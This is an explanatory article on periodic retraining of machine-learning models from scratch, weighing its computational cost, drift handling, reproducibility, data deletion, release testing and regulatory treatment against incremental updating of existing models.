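# Periodic retraining from scratch: what it costs and how it compares with updating an existing model

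## What periodic retraining from scratch is and where it is used

Periodic retraining from scratch is a way to keep a machine-learning model up to date. At fixed intervals, often a week or a month, the model's operators train a completely new model on recent data to replace the old one, which they discard. Critics say this wastes the computation that went into earlier models, while defenders say the method is simple, reliable and hard to outperform.

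### Why deployed models go stale

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights. The training procedure runs the network on examples with known correct answers, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating these steps many times. The model is then deployed, meaning that it is used on inputs whose correct answers are not yet known. Its weights stay the same after training unless someone trains it again.

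*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical network that predicts the next day's average price of electricity. Its inputs might include the current spot price, the weather, fuel prices and the condition of the power plants. Each training example, or "data pair", consists of one day's inputs and the price that followed. If the region builds many wind farms, windy days, which used to have little to do with the price, will bring cheap power, but the network's weights will still encode the old relation. Engineers call such a change drift, meaning a change over time in the data or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Staleness is the loss of accuracy that builds up while a deployed model goes without an update.

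In *Lecture 6* of a course on building machine-learning products, Tobin, Le and Rachakonda (2022) distinguish four kinds of drift. Drift can be sudden, as with a pandemic or a bug in the software that prepares the data, or gradual, as when users' tastes change. It can also be periodic, following the seasons, or temporary, for instance while somebody is attacking the model. They also note that a model can still work well after a large change in its inputs if the change doesn't affect the answers, so drift doesn't always make a model stale.

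Models go stale at very different rates. Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *X-split Argus*, measured the rate for a model that predicts which ads people will click. They froze the weights and tested the model on single days, with gaps of zero to four days after the last training data. The model's lead over the existing production system, on a standard error measure, shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day, even though the model kept receiving fresh user histories as input. At that rate, it would lose most of its 0.81 percent lead in the main offline comparison within two weeks, though four days of measurements are a weak basis for extrapolating to fourteen.

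*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results from the Dutch bank ING. The researchers trained models to forecast processor and memory use on eight machines, then tested them without retraining on the rest of a nine-month record. The error of the memory forecasts rose gradually on five machines, while most of the processor forecasts held roughly steady. On one machine, the processor forecast became very inaccurate in the first weeks and then recovered without retraining, apparently because the data had returned to its old pattern.

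### The window and the replacement period

Kumar and colleagues call periodic retraining from scratch "model replacement" and define it with two numbers. The first is N, the number of data pairs in the training window, which is the stretch of recent data on which each new model trains. The second is τ (the Greek letter tau), the replacement period, which is the time between one retraining and the next. At times 0, τ, 2τ and so on, the procedure runs like this:

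1. Reset all the network's weights to new random values.
2. Train the network on the N most recent data pairs.
3. Freeze the weights and use the network for every prediction until a further τ time steps have passed, then return to step 1.

If θₜ denotes the model's weights at time t and τ is the retraining interval, then θₜ₊₁ = θₜ unless t is a multiple of τ. Each retraining discards all the old weights, so successive models resemble each other only because they share a design and their training windows overlap.

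In the electricity example, the window is twelve months and a new model replaces the old one at the end of each month. With one data pair a day, N is about 365 and τ about 30. The model that takes over on 1 July has trained on prices from the previous July to June, and the one that replaces it on 1 August has trained on August to July, so they share eleven months of data. Twelve successive models therefore train from scratch on each day's data pair before it drops out of the window. In general, the number of models that train on each data pair is N/τ, with both measured in the same unit of time. This ratio is useful for comparing real systems.

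Kumar and colleagues say the cost of training limits how often the model can be replaced. They attribute the short window to computation, which grows with the amount of data. Recent prices tend to resemble future prices more closely than old ones do, but they observe that this alone wouldn't rule out older data, because one could train on everything and give recent pairs more weight. Other fields use the same two settings under other names. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025), a review for the bioprocessing industry, calls them "window size" and "step size", and warns that a model with too short a window adapts to noise, while one with too long a window adapts poorly to an abrupt change.

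Kumar and colleagues introduce the method as training a new model "from scratch on buffered data". The buffer here is only the stored window, which is twelve months of prices on a disk. It is easy to confuse with a replay buffer, which is a stock of past examples used for extra training of a model whose weights carry over from one update to the next.

Full-history retraining also starts from random weights, but it trains on all the data gathered so far. After ten years, the electricity company would be training each new network on ten years of prices instead of one. The cost would rise with every replacement, whereas the cost of training on a twelve-month window stays about level. *Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) describes industry practice as retraining "on all, past and new, data", which is the full-history form. Many experiments also use full-history retraining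 as their baseline. A method that looks ten times cheaper than that baseline may have a much smaller advantage, or none, over retraining on only the last year of data.

### The alternatives

A company that doesn't want to start from random weights every month has several other options.

A warm start begins a training run from an earlier model's weights. The July network would start from the June network's final weights but could still train on the full twelve-month window, as it would when retrained from scratch.

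Incremental training goes further by keeping a single model and training it on new data as the data arrives. The simplest version uses only the new data, which can cause forgetting, where performance on earlier data falls after training on later data. Verwimp and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on news up to 2017 and then updated it on newer articles. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell by 10 percent on news from 2018 and 2019 but rose by 5 percent on news from earlier years. That trade-off might be worthwhile for forecasting electricity prices, since nobody needs to predict last year's prices again, but not if last year's conditions come back.

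The usual remedy is replay, in which operators keep a sample of old examples and mix it into the new data at each update. *WeSearch* (2026) describes this approach in the search engine of the Chinese messaging app WeChat, where each round of training continues from the previous checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and combines new queries and documents with a curated pool of older samples.

Instead of following a fixed schedule, operators can retrain only when something triggers it, such as a drop in accuracy or a statistical test that detects drift. They must still choose whether to train from scratch or update the existing model. The ING researchers tested triggered retraining as a substitute for their monthly schedule. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a system for managing risk in online commerce that trains its existing model further when a seven-day average of the system's main quality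 indicator falls by 5 percent.

Finally, the weights can stay fixed while the model looks up current facts in an external memory. Kumar and colleagues describe how the system searches the memory for examples similar to each new input and gives them to the network along with that input. Many chatbots do this. The approach saves computation on training, but the search takes more computation as the memory grows.

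Engineers distinguish stateless training from stateful training. In *Machine Learning Q and AI*, Raschka (2024) describes stateless training as training each new model from scratch, typically on a sliding window of data, and stateful training as continuing from the existing model's current weights. Periodic retraining from scratch is stateless training on a schedule. Raschka says stateless training is the more conventional approach and prevails for models built from decision trees, because the standard software for these models can't fine-tune them the way one fine-tunes a neural network.

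### Windows and schedules in industry

*Look Before You Launch* (Askari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest current example, a system that predicts how fast a given training job would run on each of the more than 20 types of hardware in Meta's data centres. The system consists of gradient-boosted trees, which are large collections of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Every night a pipeline refits the whole system on a window of the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 job attempts, and publishes a new version, which the software that launches jobs picks up automatically. So τ is one day, and each job attempt contributes to about 30 successive models. Starting from scratch here means growing all the trees again, since there are no neural-network weights to reset. The window moves forward partly because Meta's data table keeps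 its rows for a limited period, so the data from any fixed start date would eventually be gone.

A similar case in cloud computing requires much more computation. The payment company Alipay predicts the load on its servers so that it can add or remove capacity in advance. *Continual Learning in Predictive Autoscaling* (Hao, Chu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the common solution is to retrain periodically from scratch, in practice on the past month's data, a window long enough to cover the regular cycles in traffic. For a single application in a single zone, the models that estimate processor use need about 119 gigabytes of stored data and 113 minutes on 16,000 processor cores, or roughly 30,000 core-hours.

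ING retrains its capacity forecasting models monthly. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues explain that weekly or fortnightly retraining might have been better, but each data series has its own model, so the running time adds up, and a large organisation has to validate every model before it goes live again. The system was a proof of concept covering 16 series, so this is evidence of how one team reasoned more than of how banks in general operate.

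Quite different businesses also retrain monthly or weekly. *A Machine-Learning-Based Gas Lift Optimization Workflow for Unconventional Fields* (2026) describes a model that helps set the gas injection rate for oil wells in the Bakken field. The operators retrain it every month on the latest data, test the old and new models on data that neither has trained on, and promote the new one only if it does better. A month can therefore pass without a replacement, unlike in the definition with a fixed τ. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, retrains the forecasting models in *TTF* (2025) weekly, with an extra round whenever the error rises noticeably, for instance by 2 percent over seven days.

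Some large neural networks for recommendation and advertising are updated daily from an existing model instead of being retrained from scratch each day. *GenPage* (2026), on a model that assembles the Netflix homepage, calls daily retraining from scratch "prohibitively expensive". Netflix uses a hybrid schedule for this model. It occasionally runs a large training pass on a broad historical window, and between passes it updates the model daily from the previous day's checkpoint, using the latest day's data plus a sample of older data. According to a secondhand summary in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, another Netflix model is trained from scratch monthly and fine-tuned daily. The advertising model of Ploshkin and colleagues is also updated daily, on the most recent three days of clicks.

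Some papers report the period a model's training data covers but give no retraining schedule. *OneTrans* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes a live-traffic test at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and Douyin, that compared a new recommendation model with the existing one. It states that both had been trained on the past 1.5 years of production data. This shows how much history a large recommender may use, but not whether ByteDance replaces the model at intervals or starts from random weights when it does.

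It is hard to say how common the practice is overall. Kumar and colleagues write that it is "commonly used in production systems" but give no count. Verwimp and colleagues base a similar claim largely on engineering guides, including a 2021 Google white paper, that assume retraining means starting from scratch. These guides are decent evidence of what their writers consider normal. Researchers who need a realistic baseline make comparable assumptions. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), an experiment on loan defaults, retrains every year on the previous three years of data and describes rolling windows as widely used under drift. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, uses weekly retraining as its practical benchmark on the grounds that daily updates are uncommon in real settings.

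Tobin and colleagues recommend periodic retraining, for example weekly on the last month's data, as the first strategy to try after ad hoc retraining. They wrote in 2022 that most engineers were still retraining whenever they felt like it. If that was right, many deployed models had no fixed retraining interval τ. The company papers don't show how common periodic retraining is, because firms choose which systems to write about, and a monthly job that rebuilds a modest forecasting model seldom gets a paper.

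## The case that it wastes computation and withholds old knowledge

Kumar and colleagues use the example of an electricity company to criticize periodic retraining from scratch on two grounds. Training a new network each month is "likely wasteful" because it gains nothing from the computation used to train earlier ones. And since no network ever trains on more than twelve months of data, the company gives up any skill that would take longer to develop. They do credit the method with avoiding loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn from new data after long training, because each network starts from random weights. They treat the method as a simple baseline that a better design ought to beat, and say that finding that design is still an open problem.

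### Reward under a limit on computation

A charge of waste needs some measure of what the computation is for. Kumar and colleagues propose that a learning system should earn the highest possible average reward over an unlimited future, while staying within a limit on computation at each time step. The reward is a score for each prediction. For the electricity company it could be the squared error with a minus sign, so that a forecast of 50 scores −9 if the price turns out to be 53. If Rₜ is the reward at time t, the quantity to maximise is

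r̄ = lim inf E[(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T) / T] as T → ∞

where E stands for the expected value. This is the average score per prediction over the first T steps, as T grows without end. The "lim inf" deals with averages that never settle down, by taking the lowest level to which they keep returning.

They leave the form of the limit open because processor time may be scarce in one system and communication between processors in another. For the electricity company, they suggest a weekly budget of arithmetic operations. They measure use roughly, by multiplying the number of weights by the number of gradient steps (each step is one small adjustment of all the weights). On such a budget, a company with a large enough network can't retrain it from scratch every day.

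Only future predictions earn reward under this objective, so forgetting reduces reward only if the lost knowledge becomes useful again. Even then, a system that relearns quickly loses little. Oddly, as Kumar's group acknowledges, no finite stretch of time affects an average taken over infinite time. A system that predicts terribly for its first 10,000 steps, or 27 years at one prediction a day, can therefore score as well as one that predicts well from the start.

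The problem exists only because computation is limited. A company with unlimited computation and memory could repeat earlier work without harm, retraining on all its data after every new data pair. The network would forget nothing, because each run would include all the old data, and it would lose no plasticity, because each run would start from random weights.

So retraining from scratch is wasteful only in that the same computation could have produced something better. By the rough measure above, a method that needed a twelfth of the gradient steps could train a network with twelve times as many weights using the same amount of computation, though the larger network would also need more computation for every prediction.

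Verwimp and colleagues turn the problem round. They hold accuracy at the level of a model trained from scratch and ask how little computation can reach it, which is easier to test, because an experimenter needs only a target accuracy and a way to measure computation. Their main target is full-history retraining, which they call "time inefficient, sub-optimal and unsustainable". New data typically amount to much less than the data a company already has, they point out, and some large models take more than 10,000 GPU-days to train. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most neural-network training.)

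### Counting the repeated work

The electricity company uses each data pair in N/τ = 12 successive training runs. Each new network's training window shares a fraction 1 − τ/N = 11/12 of its data with the previous network's window.

Researchers who forecast real electricity prices repeat far more work than that. *Regularization for electricity price forecasting* (2024) describes refitting every day on a rolling 728-day window, so each day's data enters 728 successive fits. Because the study uses a separate model for each hour of the day, its test period of just over five years requires about 44,000 fits for every forecasting method in each market.

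Suppose the electricity company trains its first network on twelve months of data and then updates it monthly for five years. The table shows how many months of data each method processes per epoch, or pass through the training data. K is the total number of updates, here 60, and k is a particular update's place in the sequence. The table excludes the first network because every method has to train it.

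| Method | Data at update k | Total after K updates | Months of data, K = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on a recent window | N | KN | 720 |
| Full-history retraining | N + kτ | KN + τK(K + 1)/2 | 2,550 |
| Incremental training on new data only | τ | Kτ | 60 |
| Incremental training with one replayed example per new one | 2τ | 2Kτ | 120 |

Full-history retraining processes 13 months of data at the first update and 72 at the sixtieth, and its total grows quadratically with the number of updates. If the company continued for ten years instead of five, the total for the recent window would double to 1,440 months, while the full-history total would rise to 8,700, about 3.4 times its five-year figure.

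Bouvier, Nicolae and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data-Parallel Continual Learning with Asynchronous Distributed Rehearsal Buffers*, measured this growth on a supercomputer. They divided ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs, into four parts with 250 categories each, and trained an image classifier as each part arrived. Over the four stages, retraining from scratch on all the data so far processes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 parts for each epoch run per stage, while incremental training processes four. Running time grew quadratically with the number of parts for retraining from scratch and linearly for incremental training.

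In the electricity example, incremental training on new data alone processes 12 times less data than retraining on the recent window and 42.5 times less than retraining on the full history. The choice of baseline therefore changes the apparent saving by a factor of about 3.5. Replaying one old example for every new one reduces the two ratios to 6 and about 21.

### Why twelve is a ceiling

These totals measure how much data is processed, not accuracy. Processing the same prices twelve times is wasteful only if the old weights already capture what the network can learn from those prices, and if the network can retain that knowledge while it learns from the new month. If it can't, the repetition is needed for good accuracy.

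In the ImageNet experiment, Bouvier and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's five best guesses. Retraining from scratch reached 91 percent accuracy over all the categories, while incremental training on new data reached only about 23 percent. Replay raised this to 80.55 percent. It drew on a stored sample of 30 percent of the photographs and added seven old examples to every 56 new ones, which increased the data processed by only an eighth. That is a good trade-off for many purposes, but accuracy is still more than ten points lower than with retraining from scratch.

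The test suits retraining from scratch fairly well because it weights categories from the first and last parts equally. The electricity company only has to predict future prices, so it might lose much less from forgetting.

The company could therefore cut its computation by at most a factor of twelve under the table's assumptions that every method makes the same number of passes and reaches the same accuracy. Replay, extra passes over the new month, or an occasional fresh start would reduce the saving. The company could cut the repetition much more simply by replacing its network every quarter instead of every month. Each data pair would then enter four training runs instead of twelve, but the network would become more out of date between replacements.

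### Old training as a sunk cost

The computation used to train last month's network is a sunk cost, meaning that the company can't get it back. The amount used is therefore no reason to keep the weights. The choice should depend on how much more computation each option needs.

If training from scratch takes 100 processor-hours and continuing from the old weights reaches the same accuracy in 40, continuing saves 60 hours, no matter how long the old network took to train. If continuing also took 100 hours, starting from the old weights would save no computation.

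In *Same Accuracy, Twice as Fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) accept that the computation used in earlier training can't be recovered, but argue that the training can still leave a useful starting point. In their first test, they trained an image classifier on 70 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, and then added the other 30. Continuing to train on all the data, with no other change, was no faster than starting again and ended with slightly lower accuracy, 65.3 percent against 65.9. The old weights helped only after the researchers changed how the second round of training worked, which in their headline result cut the computation by a factor of up to 2.7.

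This strengthens the complaint about waste but also narrows it. Discarding a network that took a lot of computation to train is a mistake only if somebody knows how to use it to produce a new network as accurate as one trained from scratch, with less computation.

### Knowledge that takes longer than a year

The complaint about the short window is more speculative. Kumar and colleagues write of complex skills that "might only be developed" over a much longer period, but they don't name one for electricity prices. Some are easy to imagine. A twelve-month window holds about one winter's worth of data, so none of the company's networks could learn how a mild winter differs from a harsh one, or what happens to prices in the kind of drought that comes every five years. They also couldn't learn how the market tends to change from one year to the next, although predicting such changes would help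 raise the average reward.

Under the same objective, leaving out old data does harm only if the old patterns return and can't be learned equally well from the most recent twelve months. Ordinary seasonal patterns mostly don't meet this condition, since every window contains a full cycle of seasons. Any skills lost to a short window would have to depend on rarer or slower patterns, and their value is an empirical question.

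Forecasters of real electricity prices tend to look back further than twelve months, though not indefinitely. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) uses windows of up to 728 days. One of its benchmarks averages the forecasts from six windows, three of them between 56 and 112 days long and three close to two years. Another averages all 673 possible windows from 56 to 728 days, which means fitting the same model 673 times to make one forecast. These benchmarks combine recent data with a broader range of older data, but they require even more repeated computation.

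If every retraining starts from random weights, a longer data window restores old knowledge but requires more computation. In the electricity example, using the full history increases the data processed from 720 months to 2,550.

Storing all the earlier data doesn't remove the difficulty either, as Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) show in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*. They gave each update of an image classifier a fixed budget of 400 gradient steps on 1,500 images each, or 600,000 images in all. Every earlier image was available for training, but there were 1.5 million of them by the fifth update, so the budget covered only 40 percent, and by the twentieth it covered a quarter.

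Updating the existing weights could in principle address both complaints. After five years of updates, a network might still retain something it learned from its first winter of data, even if the company had long since deleted that data, though forgetting would limit how much.

### Computation compared with storage, labels and staff

For datasets of ordinary size, storage costs too little to force a company to keep its window short, whatever happens to the price of computation. At the cloud prices that Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues quote, keeping the CLEAR collection of images costs at most 6 cents a month, while a single training run on it costs about $100. Verwimp and colleagues cite 66 cents a month for storing ImageNet and $500 for training on it once, so one training run costs as much as 63 years of storage. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) report in *Forget Forgetting* that renting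 a machine with eight A100 GPUs costs over $30 an hour, more than storing a terabyte of data for a month.

Storing data has only fairly recently become cheaper than training on it. Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* that storing a collection of 39 million photographs would cost $350 million at 1987 prices and $83 at 2017 prices. They put the cost of training on it with a standard replay method at more than $2,000.

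Some of these comparisons are rough. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars estimate that the hard disks for a larger version of ImageNet cost about a fiftieth as much as training a vision model on it once. But their figure for training time comes from the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, which trained models to translate text. The ratio could be off by a good deal without changing the conclusion.

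Research on incremental training has mostly assumed that storage is scarce and computation is plentiful. Verwimp and colleagues examined 77 papers from four leading conferences and found that all but three restricted how many old examples a method could store, while more than half didn't mention the cost of computation. That work offers limited guidance to a company with cheap disks and expensive processors.

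*Understanding Data Storage and Ingestion for Large-Scale Deep Recommendation Model Training* (Zhao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) reports that at Meta, storing data and preparing it for training can use more electricity than the GPUs that do the training. For one recommendation model, a single training run selected its data from 26 petabytes (26 million gigabytes) and read about a third of the bytes. Retraining from scratch uses more of this electricity than updating a model on new data, because it has to read and prepare the old data again.

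However, the runs that produce Meta's released models are only a small part of its training. Before each release, engineers test ideas in hundreds or thousands of small runs, combine the best ideas in tens or hundreds of large runs, and then train a few release candidates. Even if updating old weights eliminated the computation needed for the release candidates, most of the large runs would remain.

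Labels, the correct answers attached to training examples, can cost more than computation. The electricity company gets them free because the market publishes the price the next day, and an advertising system gets them free from users' clicks, but labels that experts have to write cost money. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that in 2024 labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as the final training runs of leading language models. They compare labelling firms' revenues from all customers with the training costs of a handful of well-known models, and they leave out the computation used for experiments, so the true ratio may be much lower.

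They also describe a small model for writing database queries that took $360 of computation to train and, by their estimate, $60,000 worth of labels. Retraining from scratch doesn't waste the $60,000, because every later model can reuse the labels. Repeating the training twelve times would add only about $4,300.

Companies would also have to pay staff to build and maintain any cleverer method of updating. Large language-model companies spend so much on computation that the savings could easily cover this cost. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $142 million on computation for research and development in the first three quarters of 2025, against $48 million on staff. Its competitor Z.ai spent $183 million on computation and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. It isn't known how much of that computation repeats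 earlier training.

Retraining costs far less in electricity forecasting. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) recommends recalibrating models every day and says that a method needing more than 30 to 60 minutes to recalibrate is unlikely to be suitable. The networks in *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* (2021) took much less time, between 51 and 82 seconds each on a single GPU. Retraining an ensemble of four of the slowest networks daily would use about 33 hours of GPU time a year, less than the two days spent searching for good settings. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $100 a year. Eliminating eleven-twelfths of the retraining would save the company roughly $90, so the example Kumar's group chose is a strong argument only for networks much larger than these.

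## The case for retraining from scratch as the default

Practitioners defend periodic retraining from scratch mainly because it is easy to run. Each job trains a model on a window of data and needs nothing from earlier jobs, so engineers can understand, repeat and repair it on its own. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study of machine-learning engineers, one engineer explained daily retraining by saying "we wanted to start simple", with a single batch job and no separate schedules to worry about.

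Starting from random weights also avoids loss of plasticity, but the operational case for retraining doesn't depend on this. The main weakness of the operational case is that a company can get many of the same benefits by saving copies of a model that it keeps updating.

### Reproducing a model

When a model behaves strangely, engineers may want to rebuild it to find out why. To rebuild a model trained from scratch, they need its code, its settings, the data in its training window and its random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. If the model has instead been updated monthly for five years, they need all of these for the original training run and each of the 60 updates, and they have to repeat the updates in order.

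Saved checkpoints greatly shorten this chain. An engineer can load the 59th version and repeat only the last update. If the fault entered earlier, the engineer can find the faulty update in about six tests by testing the middle version and halving the range each time, as long as the fault shows up in a test and persists in later versions.

Retraining from scratch makes a model simpler to reproduce but doesn't guarantee it. One engineer in the interview study warned that people who load data in several parallel processes may forget to set a different random seed for each. The training data can also disappear, as old rows do from Meta's table of job attempts, so the company has to save a copy of each version's training window to be able to rebuild that version later.

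### Bad models and bad data

Sometimes a new model does worse than the one it replaced, and the operators roll back to the earlier version. Engineers in the interview study kept old or simpler models ready for this. One team switched to a second model whenever the main one deteriorated, provided the second was still performing within a set range.

Rollback is a weak reason to retrain from scratch, because a company that updates its model can keep the previous weights just as easily. After a rollback, though, the next run from scratch uses nothing from the failed model, while a company that updates its model has to resume from the older checkpoint and work out which of the data since then it can trust.

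Rollback may also be less useful than its popularity suggests. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) built a system that retrains only when it detects drift, has enough labels and measures a fall in accuracy. Each new model must pass a two-stage trial before full release, called a "canary", or the system rolls back. They tested it on 13 data streams, scoring it by the number of correct predictions minus a penalty for every retraining, alert and rollback.

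When one retraining cost as much as one wrong prediction, removing the canary, which also removed rollback, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. On a stream with deliberately corrupted inputs, the system rolled back as intended but still scored worse than policies that just retrained. At higher retraining costs, it beat all three of periodic retraining, retraining at every drift alarm, and doing nothing, but only on four streams and within a limited range of costs. The experiment counts every error equally, so it can't show what rollback is worth to a company that fears a single disastrous release.

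A better argument for practitioners is that retraining from scratch limits how long corrupted data can affect the model in service. Suppose a bug in the electricity company's software records the wrong prices for part of March. With a twelve-month window, those prices leave the training data a year later, and the last network trained on them leaves service within another month. In general the limit is N + τ, which is about 31 days for Meta's system, with its 30-day window and nightly replacement. The limit holds even if nobody notices the bug. In an updated network, the effect of the wrong prices will probably fade, but there is no date by which it must be gone.

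Thirteen months is a long wait, so a company that notices the bug will correct the prices and retrain immediately, on twelve months of data. Restoring a checkpoint may work better. If the company finds the bug at the start of June, it can go back to the weights from the end of February and repeat the updates for March, April and May, which is three months of data. This takes less training than starting from scratch whenever the bug is less than a year old, provided that the company knows when the bug began and that updating works as well as retraining.

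A system that updates an existing model still needs an occasional full rebuild to clear out errors that nobody finds. Rebuilding once a year on the latest twelve months of data would remove any error within two years. Monthly rebuilds would do so within thirteen months, but would require twelve times as many rebuilds. Yearly rebuilding is a reasonable compromise for many businesses, but not for those where a hidden error does serious harm.

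Tobin and colleagues warn that every retraining also adds risk, because the new data may be corrupt, unrepresentative or supplied by an attacker. They mention a bug in a retraining pipeline that stopped recommendations from updating for new users and cost millions of dollars in revenue.

### Changing features, architecture and labels

A neural network has weights for each of its inputs, so adding an input changes the shape of the network and the old weights no longer fit. Engineers who start from random weights can change the code and let the next scheduled run use the new design, and they make such changes often. Several participants in the interview study recommended focusing experiments on new input features, and one said most of their organisation's machine-learning projects were of this kind.

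Updating restricts changes to a model less than it appears to, because engineers can carry weights over into a network of a different size. Companies usually rebuild decision-tree models, but these can be updated too. In *Continuum*, Tian, Yu and Wang used XGBoost, a standard package for boosted trees, to update an ad-click model every five minutes.

A new feature can also complicate retraining from scratch. If the electricity company starts collecting a new wind forecast in July, its training window has no values for that forecast from before July. The company has to reconstruct them, fill the gaps with estimates or wait a year for a complete window.

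Sometimes the definition of a correct answer changes. If a bank lowers its threshold for a suspicious payment from 5,000 to 3,000, some of its stored labels become wrong. The straightforward response is to relabel the whole history and retrain from scratch. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) describes a method that takes less work. The system compares the old and new rules, finds the records that the change could affect, and relabels only those, which in the bank's case are the payments between the two thresholds. It then trains the existing model further on the relabeled records and some unaffected ones.

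On a benchmark of financial, demographic, security and network data, the selective method took 179 seconds on average, against 993 for relabelling everything and retraining. It reprocessed 14.7 percent of the records and caught 94.6 percent of those affected. It was 5.5 times as fast, but saved less than 14 minutes per rule change, and it requires the company to keep a record of how each label depended on the old rule. That would be worthwhile for a huge database or one whose rules change constantly, but hard to justify for most others.

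### Deleting a person's data

Suppose the electricity company also forecasts demand from household meter readings, and a customer asks it to delete theirs. The company can erase the readings that day. The network in use will still be influenced by them, but its replacement will be trained from scratch without them within a month. Researchers in machine unlearning, who study how to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model, generally judge their methods against a model retrained from scratch without those examples.

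Deleting a customer's data is much harder with an updated network, because anything useful it still retains from its first winter came from that winter's customers. To be certain of removing one customer's influence, the company must go back to a checkpoint from before the customer's first reading and repeat every update since, leaving out that customer's data. For a customer of five years, that means training on 60 months of data per epoch, compared with 12 for retraining from scratch on the recent window.

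The company could reduce this cost by dividing its customers among several smaller models and rebuilding only the one that used the deleted readings, though smaller models may be less accurate. Adjusting the weights to counteract the readings would be less expensive, but the company would struggle to prove that their influence was gone. A yearly rebuild on the remaining data would guarantee this, but customers could wait up to a year. Removing data is the reason for retraining from scratch that checkpoints address least well. It applies only to models trained on personal or licensed data, and a new model is free of the deleted records only if its labels and input features don't come from older models that used them.

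### Testing before release

Each retraining from scratch produces a complete model that has no effect until somebody releases it, so the obvious time to test it is before release. Tobin and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy on test data after every run, then either requiring a minimum score or, more often, reviewing the results by hand.

Larger organisations in the interview study typically released models in stages, for example by testing them on stored data and then on 1 percent of live traffic. Some used a "shadow" stage, in which the new model makes live predictions that users never see. A shadow stage doesn't work for recommendation systems, because users can't react to recommendations they haven't seen. One engineer said of their team's strict checks, "We'd much rather gate deploying a model than deploy a model that's bad."

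A company can run all of these checks without retraining from scratch. It can freeze a copy of its updated network, put it through the same stages and release it only if it passes. Retraining from scratch has no speed advantage either. One interviewee said a staged release could take several months, so a company that produces a new model every day can't fully test each one, however it trains them.

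Retraining from scratch makes it easier to keep test data separate from training data. If a network trained on a test example three years ago, it may have partly memorized the answer, which would make its score too high. A company that starts from random weights only has to keep the test examples out of the current run, while one that updates has to keep them out of every update. The electricity company can avoid the problem by always testing on the newest prices, but a hospital supplier with a few thousand expertly labelled scans can't replace its test set so easily.

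Many of the interviewed engineers add examples of recent failures to their test sets. Comparing a new model's score with the old one's therefore requires testing both models on the updated set.

### Rules for models that keep learning

Regulators have had to decide how often a model can change before it needs another review. In the United States, medical device makers generally need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law exempted changes that follow a "predetermined change control plan", which the FDA reviews along with the original device.

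The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will develop, test and release them, and assess the benefits and risks. Plans can cover retraining on new data, whether people or software make the changes. The agency calls the automatic kind "continuous learning" and suggests limiting how far these updates can go. Updates may be annual, continuous or anything in between.

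The manufacturer sets the pass mark in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't fix the problem, it records the failure and doesn't release the change. The plan should also explain how the training and test data for all versions relate to one another, which is simpler for a model trained in a single run.

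These recommendations don't bind manufacturers. The FDA reissued them in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which keeps the same three-part plan. Continuous learning had seen little use in practice at that point. In its coverage of the 2024 version, the trade publication Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as "locked", meaning their algorithms couldn't change over time.

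The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. Under the Act's original wording (*Article 43.4*, as reproduced on the compliance site myctrl.tools), they need a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Some systems continue to learn after release, which *Recital 128*, on the European Commission's website, describes as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". For these systems, the article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment.

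Most high-risk systems don't have to comply with the EU AI Act yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment moved the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, with a further deadline in August 2028. The amendment is a regulation of 8 July 2026, according to law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

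The FDA's plan and the European exemption both favour changes that a company has planned, limited and tested. Neither requires training to start from random weights, and an updated model can meet the same conditions. The European exemption may fit updating better, because it refers to systems that "continue to learn", and a network replaced every month by one trained from scratch doesn't obviously do that. A cautious provider would still describe these replacements in advance.

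### When engineers cost more than computation

Most of the critics' remedies, such as checkpoint archives, partial rebuilds and strict separation of test data, take engineers' time, which may cost more than the computation the remedies save.

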